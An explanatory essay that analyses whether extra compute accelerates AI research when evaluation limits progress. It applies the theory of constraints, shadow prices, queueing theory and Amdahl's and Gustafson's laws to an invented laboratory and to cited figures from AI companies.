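# Does AI research speed up with more compute when evaluation is the bottleneck?

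## How AI research is done and what makes one stage limit the rest

AI researchers look for changes that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build, then put the useful ones into the next model. A change may be a new training method, a different mixture of training data or faster code. Researchers can rarely predict from theory which changes will help, so they test a change by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing the two. These trials use computing power, or compute, which is often measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour).

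The leading AI companies buy more compute every year, but whether this speeds up their research depends on the rest of the process. After each trial, someone has to find out whether the change helped, and engineers then have to build the successful changes into a working model. If this later work goes on at a fixed pace, extra compute may produce more trials without speeding up progress.

### From an idea to the main model

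OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how research is done inside the company. Much of it aims to get one more improvement into a core model. Researchers first design the improvement. They write evaluations, which test how well a model performs, and the infrastructure for trying the idea at large scale. While a model trains, they look for bugs and for unsafe or misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. They then integrate the winning ideas into a core training run, the long computation that produces the next main model. According to OpenAI, a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop. The company also names compute as a limit, one that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

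An idea usually goes through several trials of increasing size before it is used in a core run. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on data mixing (how much text of each kind to use in training), reports how much compute such trials take. The smallest test models, with 30 million parameters, took 0.2 GPU-hours each to train. Training 1,024 models of 100 million parameters took about 1,800 GPU-hours in all, roughly the same as the 1,700 for a single model of 4 billion parameters. The whole project used an estimated 51,000 GPU-hours, of which about 34,000 went into the experiments reported in the paper and the rest into preliminary work and failed jobs.

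These prices are why teams screen ideas on small models. But a gain on a small model is only indirect evidence about a large one, so teams have to judge again at each larger size whether the gain still holds.

Most AI research is repetitive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the usual course of progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, arrive years apart. It is therefore reasonable to model research as many small changes passing through the same stages, although such a model will fit the rare large discovery badly.

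OpenAI sorts the work that its AI agents do by a list of research tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and evaluation jobs, and keep the hardware working.
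5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

These headings cover more than sixty tasks. Each phase has inputs and outputs. For "Run", the input could be a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) and its supporting software, and the output could be a set of final results. Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt and acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human research.

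Evaluation has no phase of its own in this list but is part of four of the six, because people build a test, run it, analyse the scores and decide what to do about them. The bottleneck might therefore be only one part of evaluation. For example, a laboratory might have plenty of machines to run tests but too few people to interpret the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use a shorter sequence: ideas, experiment design, experiment running and analysis. They expect that as AI takes over more of this work, human effort could shift towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly, which is also a form of evaluation.

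### What research compute pays for

Research compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for research rather than for serving customers. It covers experiments, evaluation runs and the AI agents that do research work. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.

In the best-known estimate of how a leading AI company divides its compute, Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for running models for customers. About $500 million of the research and development compute, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the other 90% as a mix of trials at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. Most of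 this was probably experimental, though people often describe the whole 90% as experiments.

The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch also had to estimate the cost of the largest model, GPT-4.5, from uncertain inputs of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the highest values give a cost of about $1.2 billion for that model, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. It is therefore much more certain that final runs took a minority of the spending than that they took exactly a tenth.

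Denain and Wu made the same estimate for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with their estimate of 9.6% for OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends on an uncertain cost for one product family and drops to about 12% without it. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave processors idle more often, between jobs or after a failure.

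Measurements from open projects support this. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded the computing used to build Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development, which includes searches for good settings, comparison experiments and failed runs, took 82.2% of 8.34 million GPU-hours. Earlier work by the same group had found that development took about half. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, now at least six, each with its own settings and data to choose. Development's share was lowest in pretraining, the first and largest stage, at 68.5%. It reached 97.5% in the stage where the team experimented with data recipes after pretraining. These percentages exclude the computing used to generate artificial training data, which the team did on different chips.

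None of these figures separates evaluation from the rest. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) does so for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, using logs of 3,534 training runs. Training took 90% of the compute. Validation, the routine check that training is working as expected, took 2.8%, and evaluation on test data took 7.2%. About a quarter of the evaluation compute went to generating samples for people to judge. The paper also divides the compute by purpose: 71% went to design and tuning, almost 14% to debugging and failed runs, 11% to follow-up experiments and safety analyses, and less than 4% to the final models.

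Evaluation could have been hard even though it used little machine time, because a GPU log doesn't record the hours people spend listening to samples or arguing over what a score means. The 7.2% also counts only tests that ran periodically during training. Moshi is one model with an unusual design, so the division of machine time may be quite different for a large text model.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no public data on how much research spending goes to running AI agents, although OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run them by mid-August 2026. OpenAI has also committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The 2024 division of compute spending may therefore no longer hold.

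### Evaluation, integration and the binding stage

Evaluation means deciding whether a change to an AI system is an improvement worth keeping, based on test scores, human judgement or both. An evaluation that has produced scores is still unfinished if nobody has made that decision. Integration means putting an accepted improvement into the main model or its code, including review and safety checks.

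Throughput and cycle time both measure the speed of this process. Throughput is the number of accepted improvements a laboratory completes in a given period, and cycle time is the time from an idea to a decision on it. A laboratory that takes ten weeks to go from idea to decision can have the same throughput as one that takes two, if it keeps five times as many ideas in progress.

Neither is the same as the amount of activity. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that its available compute had also grown. The company does not expect overall progress to grow as fast as such measures. An experiment adds to throughput only when the later stages can process its result.

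The binding stage, or bottleneck, is the stage whose capacity sets the output of the whole process, so adding capacity raises output only if it is added there. The reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 is an example. The model produced many attempts at a problem, and a second computation adjusted the model according to how good the attempts were. Producing the attempts took about eight times as long as the matching adjustment. The processors that made the adjustments were idle for roughly three quarters of the time while they waited for attempts, so adding more of them would not have sped up the training.

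Human work can also be the stage that limits the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as its AI model, Claude, produces more code.

### An invented laboratory

A made-up laboratory with round numbers makes the reasoning easier to check. Each week its staff and machines can propose 120 experiments, run 100, evaluate 50 and integrate 5 improvements. Six percent of experiments contain a change worth integrating. The first three capacities are measured in experiments and the last in improvements, and the 6% rate converts between them.

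| Stage | Weekly capacity | Improvements that this capacity could support |
|---|---:|---:|
| Propose | 120 experiments | 7.2 |
| Run | 100 experiments | 6 |
| Evaluate | 50 experiments | 3 |
| Integrate | 5 improvements | 5 |

The laboratory's output is the smallest number in the right-hand column. Evaluation is the limiting stage, at 3 improvements a week. Output would stay at 3 if new processors let the laboratory run 200 experiments a week, but it would rise to 3.6 if the laboratory could evaluate 60 experiments a week instead of 50.

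This arithmetic depends on several simplifying assumptions. Every experiment takes the same effort to evaluate, and every evaluation is correct. The staff choose which experiments to evaluate without knowing which are promising, so 6% of the evaluated experiments succeed, as in the whole pool. The capacity of each stage is also independent of the others, whereas a real laboratory can move people and machines between stages. Real experiments are far from uniform. At Kyutai, 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute.

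### What counts as progress

The laboratory's output is a count of accepted improvements, in which a trivial speed-up has the same weight as a major discovery. Algorithmic efficiency weights them differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. One simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, which algorithmic progress had cut 700-fold by 2026.

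The yearly rate is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that include a threefold gain a year for pretraining, and gains of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the quantity as a direct measure of AI progress.

The invented laboratory's progress could slow even if its throughput stayed at 3 improvements a week, or 156 a year. If each improvement cut the compute needed for training by about 0.7%, and the savings compounded, efficiency would triple over the year. If each saved half as much, efficiency would rise by a factor of only about 1.7.

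Capability is what the finished model can do. Researchers measure it imperfectly, with tools such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Another measure is the time horizon used by METR, an evaluation organisation. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Cunningham and colleagues model capability as depending on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. A company can therefore produce a more capable model without new ideas, by training an existing design with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for a case in which efficiency improves unevenly, so that AI systems become much better at optimising algorithms while their abilities in the wider economy grow more slowly.

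More compute can thus raise capability even when research has not sped up. The claim that evaluation holds research back is about accepted improvements and the efficiency gains they add up to.

### The argument against a speed-up

In its simplest form the argument has three premises:

1. Progress needs evaluated results.
2. Evaluation capacity does not rise with compute.
3. Nothing else can stand in for evaluation.

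Therefore more compute does not speed up progress.

In the hypothetical laboratory, extra compute might raise the number of experiments from 100 a week to 1,000. The staff still evaluate only 50, of which 6% are worth keeping, so the output stays at 3 useful results a week. This holds when evaluation is already the bottleneck. A laboratory with spare evaluators would gain from more experiments until another stage became the limit.

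Each premise can fail. Progress may not always need evaluated results. A laboratory could adopt plausible changes without testing them and accept an occasional harmful one. If progress means capability, larger training runs could also produce it without evaluated results.

More compute may increase evaluation capacity when the evaluation is itself a computation. If researchers judge a change by whether a model solves more problems with known answers, additional processors let them run the test more often and on more candidates. When people have to listen to speech samples, as they did for part of the work on Moshi, additional processors can produce more samples but don't increase the number of listeners.

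Extra compute may also partly substitute for evaluation. Suppose the laboratory used it to screen experiments beforehand, so that 9% of those it evaluated were worth integrating. The same 50 evaluations a week would then yield 4.5 improvements, 50% more than before, without any evaluator working faster.

Any of these failures can be partial. Doubling compute might raise evaluation capacity by a tenth, or screening might help only for a while. Economists measure these partial effects with elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent.

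## Capacity and queues when evaluation is the slowest stage

In the invented laboratory, evaluation limits output to 3 improvements a week, so the elasticity of output with respect to compute is zero. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to organise production, transport and similar work, has several models of this situation. Applied to the laboratory's numbers, they show where extra capacity would help, how long the queue grows when managers add capacity in the wrong place, and when the elasticity estimate of zero is wrong.

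### The theory of constraints

The best-known treatment is Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a general approach to management that grew out of his work in the late 1970s on scheduling for a neighbour's chicken-coop factory. *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007) reports that his program tripled the plant's output. *Theory of constraints* (Blackstone, 2001) reports that he defined a constraint as anything that limits a system's performance relative to its goal. Watson and colleagues count weak demand and company policy as constraints, as well as machines. A laboratory would have a policy constraint if every result had to go before a committee that met once a week.

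Goldratt's rule is that "an hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost for the total system," and he called an hour saved anywhere else a mirage. If the laboratory's 50 evaluations fill a 40-hour week, losing an hour of evaluation means 1.25 fewer evaluations, or 0.075 fewer improvements. Leaving processors idle for an hour doesn't reduce output as long as the evaluators still have results to judge.

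Goldratt turned the idea into five steps, which would look like this in the laboratory:

1. Identify the constraint. Here it is evaluation, at 50 experiments a week.
2. Exploit it, which means getting as much as possible from it with existing resources. Evaluators shouldn't spend time on runs that crashed, for example.
3. Subordinate everything else to it. The staff start only as many experiments as the evaluators can judge, plus a small reserve so that the evaluators never run out of work.
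4. Elevate it by adding capacity, such as more evaluators.
5. Start again, because the constraint may have moved.

A laboratory that followed this advice would leave about half of its processors idle. The same advice was hard to apply in factories. Watson and colleagues describe plants where workers ignored Goldratt's schedules and made unneeded parts to look busy, because managers judged them by their individual efficiency. A laboratory that rewarded its researchers for the number of experiments they ran would similarly encourage them to run unneeded ones.

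The evidence that the whole method beats its rivals is mixed. Watson and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, cite several studies in which it raised output and cut inventory. But some studies favoured it over just-in-time production, in which each station makes parts only when the next one needs them, while others favoured just-in-time. The narrower claim about bottlenecks doesn't depend on these comparisons, because it follows from arithmetic once the capacities are fixed.

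### What one more unit is worth

Linear programming quantifies the same idea. It finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under given limits, where both the quantity and the limits are linear in the decisions. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich invented it to solve a problem of maximising production. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* explains that the calculation also yields shadow prices. Koopmans, who shared the prize, described them in his Nobel lecture as first derivatives. A resource's shadow price is the rate at which the best attainable result improves as the amount of that resource grows.

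For the laboratory, let *x* be the number of experiments a week that pass through every stage. The problem is to maximise 0.06*x* under four limits:

- *x* ≤ 120 (proposing)
- *x* ≤ 100 (running)
- *x* ≤ 50 (evaluating)
- 0.06*x* ≤ 5 (integrating)

The answer is *x* = 50, which gives 3 improvements. Solving a companion problem, the dual, gives the shadow prices. A textbook from Texas A&M University (2023) interprets the unknowns of the dual as the marginal value of each constraint's resources. For the laboratory, the dual minimizes the total value of all capacity, subject to the capacity used by one experiment being worth at least the 0.06 improvements that the experiment yields on average. Assigning all of that value to proposing gives a total of 7.2, compared with 6 for running, 5 for integrating and 3 for evaluating. Evaluating has the smallest total, so one more evaluation a week is worth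 0.06 improvements and one more unit of any other capacity is worth nothing.

The table gives the shadow prices, in improvements a week, as the laboratory expands.

| Situation | Output | One more experiment run | One more evaluated | One more integration slot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original laboratory | 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Compute doubled (200 runs) | 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Evaluation doubled (100) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
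| Evaluation doubled, integration raised to 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling evaluation capacity would allow 6 improvements a week, but integration can handle only 5. All of the gain therefore comes from the first 33 or so extra evaluations a week. Beyond about 83 evaluations a week, integration becomes the bottleneck, and more evaluation capacity adds no further improvements.

In the last row, adding capacity to any single stage would produce no more improvements, because running and evaluation are now both limited to 100. Adding one unit to each would produce another 0.06 improvements. A manager who considered each stage separately would wrongly conclude that no investment was worth making.

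A shadow price of zero describes the next unit of compute at the laboratory's current size, and the laboratory still needs some compute. It could give up half of its running capacity without losing output, but below 50 experiments a week, each further experiment lost would mean 0.06 fewer improvements.

The shadow price of compute also differs from its market price. Dantzig and Jackson observe in *Pricing Underemployed Capacity in a Linear Economic Model* that in a perfectly competitive economy, the price of any resource in excess supply would fall to zero. In practice, owners of idle capacity still earn a return because competition is imperfect, so an AI company keeps paying for processors that add nothing to its research. If those processors could serve customers, their zero shadow price in research is a reason to move them.

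### How a backlog grows

Linear programming leaves out time, so the calculation above ignores what happens to the 50 experiments a week that nobody evaluates. In practice they may wait in a queue.

The basic result about queues is Little's law, *L* = *λW*, where *L* is the average number of items in a system, *λ* is the average arrival rate and *W* is the average time each item spends in the system. Little (1961) proved it under very general conditions in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*. The law holds for any order of service and however irregular the arrivals. Little (2011) explains in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that this is because every item in a queue is also waiting, so the queue's length added up over time equals the items' total waiting time.

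If a laboratory reaches 50 decisions a week and each idea takes ten weeks, for example, it must have 500 ideas in progress.

Now suppose the invented laboratory runs 100 experiments a week, evaluates 50 and keeps the rest for later. The queue grows by 50 a week, so 500 results are waiting after ten weeks. If the evaluators take them in order of arrival, a result that joins the queue then waits 500 ÷ 50 = 10 weeks. Throughput is still 3 improvements a week.

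Little's 1961 proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires a system whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and this queue keeps growing. He later proved a version that holds for any finite period. Over the ten weeks, the queue averages 250 results and 100 arrive each week, so the average wait is 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5 weeks. That figure counts only waiting within the ten weeks, and half of the results are still in the queue at the end. Once the evaluators have worked through those, the average wait for all 1,000 results is 5 weeks. A laboratory that measured its delays at the end of week ten would therefore underestimate the average by half.

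More compute lengthens the queue. With capacity for 200 runs a week, the laboratory would run all 120 experiments its staff can propose each week. The backlog would reach 700 after ten weeks, and a new result would wait 14 weeks. When a plant pushes in more work than the constraint can absorb, delays also spread until other stages look like new bottlenecks, according to the accountancy body ACCA in a commentary on *The Goal*, the novel in which Goldratt and Jeff Cox popularised the theory.

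Work can also lose its value while it waits. Goldratt (2006), in *Standing on the shoulders of Giants*, points out that overproduction can turn into obsolete stock when products have short lives. Experimental results may go out of date in a similar way, since a result on one version of a model may no longer apply after engineers change its data or training method. If a fifth of the queued results were out of date by the time evaluators reached them, and the evaluators found this out only by evaluating them, output would fall from 3 to 2.4. Extra compute would then slow research down by lengthening the queue.

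### Delay near full capacity

A queue can cause long delays even when evaluation capacity exceeds the number of arriving results. The simplest model of this has one evaluator, who handles one result at a time. Results arrive at random, and the time needed for each also varies at random, with many quick cases and a few long ones. If the arrival rate stays below capacity, the mean time from arrival to verdict is:

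mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

The table applies the formula to a capacity of 50 a week. The third column follows from Little's law.

| Results arriving per week | Mean time to a verdict, in weeks | Average number waiting or under evaluation | Improvements per week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 45 | 0.2 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 49 | 1 | 49 | 2.94 |

In a five-day week, these delays are half a day, one day and five days. Going from 45 to 49 arrivals raises output by 9% and makes the wait five times as long. At 50 arrivals the formula no longer applies, and the queue has no stable average length.

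The delay comes from random variation in arrivals and evaluation times. When few results arrive, the evaluator sits idle and can't make up that time when many arrive later. With perfectly regular arrivals and equal evaluation times, 49 results a week would cause no queue. The numbers would also change if several evaluators worked side by side. With five people who each judge ten results a week, an average result would take 0.1 week even with no queue. But the delay would still rise steeply near full capacity.

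Extra evaluation capacity can therefore be valuable even when it doesn't raise throughput. If 49 results arrive each week, raising weekly capacity from 50 to 55 cuts the mean time to a verdict from a week to a sixth of a week. Throughput stays at 2.94, so a shadow price calculated for throughput would be zero. The shorter wait matters if researchers need one verdict before they can design the next experiment.

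The same formula shows roughly how much time extra compute saves at a stage with spare capacity. If 50 experiments a week arrive at processors that can run 100 a week, the mean time to finish one is 0.02 weeks. Doubling the processors' speed cuts that to about 0.007 weeks, which saves a little over two hours on machines that run day and night. That saving is tiny compared with a ten-week evaluation queue, and it fits Goldratt's description of such savings as a mirage.

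### Dropping results and screening candidates

A laboratory can avoid a backlog of 500 results by discarding those it has no time to evaluate. Little's law still holds for the rest, as Little noted in 1961, provided *λ* counts only the arrivals that join the queue. If the laboratory accepts 50 of the 100 results each week and discards the others at random, the ever-growing backlog disappears and output remains at 3. The ten-week wait therefore comes from keeping every result, but the compute used to produce the discarded results is still wasted.

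Discarding experiments also makes extra ones modestly useful, because they help keep the evaluator busy. Trietsch (2004), in *From the Flawed “Theory of Constraints” to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, examines a random queue with a cap on its length. A short queue reduces waiting but sometimes runs empty, leaving the server idle. When arrivals match capacity, a cap of 19 items keeps the server busy 95% of the time, and a cap of 99 keeps it busy 99% of the time.

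More arrivals reduce that risk. Suppose the laboratory allows at most four results to be waiting or under evaluation. If 50 results arrive a week, the evaluators in this model are busy 80% of the time and complete 40 evaluations a week. If 100 arrive, they are busy almost 97% of the time and complete about 48. Output rises from 2.4 improvements a week to 2.9, and a typical result accepted for evaluation still gets a verdict within a few working hours. However, the laboratory discards about half of its results, and once the evaluators are always busy, more experiments no longer help in this way.

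The gain could be much larger if the laboratory chooses which results to discard. It could use spare compute to screen candidates before evaluation, for example by repeating each trial or testing the change on a second model size. If screening raised the share of useful changes among the 50 evaluated experiments from 6% to 9%, output would rise from 3 useful changes to 4.5.

The screen need not be very accurate. To produce 4.5 useful changes among 50 candidates, it has to pass 75% of the 6 useful changes in the week's 100 experiments and about 48% of the others. So a useful change needs to be only about one and a half times as likely to pass as a useless one. Because useful changes are rare, output rises by roughly the same factor.

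*LinMix* uses small trial models for this kind of screening. This shows that the approach is practical, but not how much it raises the share of good candidates in general. The rise from 6% to 9% is an assumption, and it holds only if the screening scores predict the results of a full evaluation.

When evaluators already have plenty to do, using more compute to produce more results of the same kind therefore doesn't help, but using it to improve what reaches them still can. If the screen in this example required doubling compute, output would rise by half, an elasticity of about 0.58 over that range instead of zero.

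Integration and the supply of ideas limit these gains. With a perfect screen, the evaluators would find all 6 useful changes among the 100 experiments, but only 5 could be integrated. Even with unlimited integration, screening could not raise output above about 7 useful changes a week, because the staff propose only 120 experiments a week and only about 7 of them are useful.

Screening also raises the value of one more evaluation a week from 0.06 improvements to 0.09. Using compute for screening fits Goldratt's second step, exploiting the constraint, even though the money goes to a stage that is not the constraint.

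### Unequal, irregular and adjustable work

All of these calculations use the same value for every improvement and the same evaluation time for every experiment. Followers of Goldratt handle a similar problem in factories by ranking products by how much each one earns per minute of time at the bottleneck. Watson and colleagues mention that shops have used the same measure to decide which goods to put on limited shelf space.

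A laboratory could rank experiments by their expected value per unit of evaluation time. Suppose an ordinary experiment takes one unit and has a 6% chance of yielding an improvement worth 1, while a more ambitious one takes five units and has a 20% chance of yielding an improvement worth 2. The expected value per unit is 0.06 for the ordinary experiment and 0.08 for the ambitious one. The laboratory should evaluate the ambitious one first, even though it would then accept fewer improvements. If extra compute made more ambitious experiments of this kind possible, progress would rise while throughput fell.

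Results also arrive irregularly, since a new cluster of processors may produce many at once and a failed one may produce none for days. If 80 results arrived one week and 20 the next, evaluators who can judge 50 a week could judge all 100 by carrying 30 over. If they discarded whatever they couldn't finish within the week, they would judge only 70. A queue is therefore useful until it is long enough to keep the evaluators busy through a quiet period, and the 500-item backlog is far longer than that.

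The assumption of fixed capacity is probably the most doubtful. A laboratory can hire people or move them between stages, and capacities vary from week to week as people fall ill or a result proves hard to interpret. Trietsch argues in his polemical paper that Goldratt's rule about lost and saved hours holds only when capacities are fixed and no two jobs compete for the same resource, which in his view never happens. When capacities vary, the bottleneck moves. In his example, two resources can each handle 100 units on average, but together they deliver only 88 because whichever has less capacity in a given period limits the output.

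When the slowest stage changes from week to week, extra compute has some value on average, because running experiments is sometimes the slowest stage. Trietsch proposes measuring how often each stage is the bottleneck. As a rule of thumb, the fraction of time a stage is the bottleneck should roughly equal its share of the system's total economic value, so expensive resources should be the bottleneck often and cheap ones rarely.

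Suppose that evaluation made up 10% of the laboratory's value and limited output in 90% of weeks, while compute made up 80% and limited output in 5%. Expanding evaluation by 1% would cost 0.1% of the total value and raise average output by about 0.9%. Expanding compute by 1% would cost eight times as much and raise output by about 0.05%. If these figures persisted, the laboratory would be spending too little on evaluation relative to compute.

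The rule assumes that a laboratory can buy more of each capacity in small amounts at a steady price. This is plausible for automated tests, which run on the same processors as the experiments, but less so for the judgement of experienced researchers, who take years to train.

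## Steps that do not get faster: Amdahl's law applied to research

Capacity and queues determine how many results a laboratory can handle, but some research depends more on how soon one result can lead to the next. If each experiment builds on the last, a team has to code, run, evaluate and decide before it can start again, so the length of that cycle limits how many successive experiments it can complete in a year.

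Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up part of a sequence like this. Let the whole sequence take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that goes to steps that become *k* times faster. Those steps now take *p*/*k*, and the others still take 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

As *k* grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). If a fifth of the time can't be shortened, the whole sequence can never become more than five times faster.

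Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations, in a paper against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for managing data, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. A 40% share limits the speed-up to 2.5 times. Amdahl thought special-purpose machines might halve the share but would probably not cut it to a third of its original size, so he put the upper limit at five to seven times.

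The encyclopedia entry *Amdahl's law* defines speed-up in terms of latency, the time a task takes, for a fixed amount of work. The capacity model instead concerns throughput, the rate at which tasks are finished. If a laboratory starts one project a day, halving the length of its projects brings each result sooner, but throughput stays at one project a day.

When steps follow one another with no waiting between them, a day saved at any step shortens the whole sequence by a day. Goldratt's rule that saving time away from the bottleneck gains nothing therefore doesn't apply within a single sequence.

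### A 20-day research cycle

Suppose a team needs 20 days to test one idea: 4 for coding, 8 for running experiments, 5 for evaluating the results, and 3 for deciding what to do and integrating the change. The table shows how much faster the cycle becomes when some steps speed up.

| Situation | Coding | Running | Evaluating | Deciding and integrating | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
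| Original cycle | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Coding ten times faster | 0.4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 16.4 | 1.22 |
| Coding and running ten times faster | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 9.2 | 2.17 |
| Coding and running take no time | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 |

In the third row, the team goes from about 18 to about 40 cycles a year, but it cannot exceed 46 while evaluating and deciding take 8 days. Anthropic has reported the same kind of limit in its code review.

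If extra compute shortens runs proportionally, the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute equals the share of the cycle spent on runs. This is initially 0.4, so 1% more compute means about 0.4% more cycles a year. Once coding and running are both ten times faster, the elasticity falls below 0.09. Halving the evaluation time would then save 2.5 days, about twice as much as eliminating the remaining coding and running time.

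More compute may not shorten the runs in proportion. Some calculations have to be done in order, however many processors are available. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives simulations of physical systems as an example. Training a model is also partly sequential, because each adjustment starts from the model that the previous one produced. Ten times as many processors can make each adjustment faster, but the processors also have to spend time exchanging results.

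The law also holds the length of the other steps fixed. If AI agents wrote the code in 0.4 days but the team then needed 8 days instead of 5 to evaluate results from code it hadn't written, the cycle would take 19.4 days and almost all of the gain would disappear. A cycle can also get shorter without any step getting faster. If evaluators did three of their five days' work on partial results, while the experiment was still running, the cycle would drop to 17 days.

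In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) discusses a software vendor's report that AI agents made one part of chip design up to 50 times faster. Wang warns against assuming that the time needed to deliver a chip falls by the same factor, and proposes measuring the time until engineers accept a change. If the accelerated part had taken a fifth of the total time, making it 50 times faster would have made the whole process only 1.24 times faster.

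### Doing more in the same time

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) countered pessimism about parallel computers with results from Sandia National Laboratories. On a machine with 1,024 processors, three scientific programs ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster than a single processor would have run them. The programs' serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200.

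Gustafson's explanation was that people who get a larger machine rarely use it to solve the same problem. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and the program runs for about as long as before. He therefore held the time fixed and asked how long a single processor would need for the enlarged problem. If the parallel machine spends a share *s* of its time on serial work and has *N* processors, the answer is:

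scaled speed-up = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *N*

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are consistent because Amdahl's describes how much faster a fixed job finishes, while Gustafson's describes how much more work can be done in a fixed time.

In the 20-day cycle, a lab could keep the 8 days of running and use ten times the compute to run ten experiments instead of one. Gustafson's law gives a scaled speed-up of 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. Using the same compute to shorten the single experiment would give a speed-up of at most 1.56.

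The figure of 4.6 holds only if the rest of the work doesn't grow. That was approximately true of Gustafson's programs, where serial work such as loading the program took about as long for a large problem as for a small one. It is less plausible for evaluation. Suppose the ten experiments share the same code and lead to one decision, but the same people need five days to evaluate each experiment. The cycle then takes 4 + 8 + 50 + 3 = 65 days, compared with 200 days for ten separate cycles, so the gain is 3.1 times. Running more experiments in parallel would bring the gain closer to 4, but not above it.

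### When breadth can replace sequence

Running many experiments at once is most useful when researchers already know what they want to try. For example, a team comparing mixtures of training data can choose a thousand mixtures in advance and train a small model on each.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, modelled the choice between parallel and sequential testing for product designers seeking the best candidate on a list. Parallel testing takes a single round, but it includes tests that an early success would have made unnecessary. If designers learn nothing from one test that affects the next, sequential testing has no advantage unless the firm lacks the resources to test in parallel.

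In their model, the best number of batches grows roughly with the square root of 2*cN*/*d*, where *c* is the cost of one test, *N* the number of candidates and *d* the cost of waiting for one round. With 100 equally likely candidates and a wait that costs as much as ten tests, the best plan is to test batches of 40, 30, 20 and 10, stopping when the right one is found. On average this takes two rounds and 65 tests.

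Extra compute can change this plan in two ways. If it made tests ten times cheaper but no faster, the designers should test all 100 candidates at once. If it made tests ten times faster but no cheaper, they should use about 13 smaller batches. They would then need about 55 tests on average and finish in roughly half the time one round used to take. According to Loch and colleagues, when new methods made testing chemical compounds much cheaper, drug companies went from testing perhaps 5 or 10 compounds per round to testing hundreds or thousands.

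AI researchers often lack a complete list of ideas to try, because some ideas occur to them only after they see an earlier result. Suppose a team needs five discoveries, each building on the one before, and each attempt takes one 20-day cycle and has a 6% chance of success. With one attempt per cycle, the team would need about 83 cycles on average, or more than four and a half years. With 50 independent attempts per cycle, it would have a 95% chance of at least one success in each cycle and would finish in about 105 days on average.

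Breadth is very valuable up to that point, if the team can evaluate 50 attempts as quickly as one. Beyond it, even unlimited compute for further attempts could save only about 5 days, because five discoveries in a row take at least 100 days.

### The limit on sequential experiments

Tom Davidson has considered this limit as an objection to very fast AI progress. His note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought labels as rough, mostly discusses whether laboratories would run short of compute. In the sequential version of the objection, progress would stall even with plenty of compute if researchers had to do experiments one after another and could not shorten them past a certain point. Adding researchers and experiments would help almost in proportion at first, and then so little that a tenfold acceleration would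 be practically out of reach.

Davidson accepts that some such limit exists but doubts it is this severe. If other sciences worked this way, expanding research would at some point have become useless, and he knows of no case where that happened. It would also be a coincidence if research had gained greatly from growing to the size of today's laboratories but would gain little from growing further. Finally, he thinks the objection underestimates how much researchers could improve and speed up their experiments.

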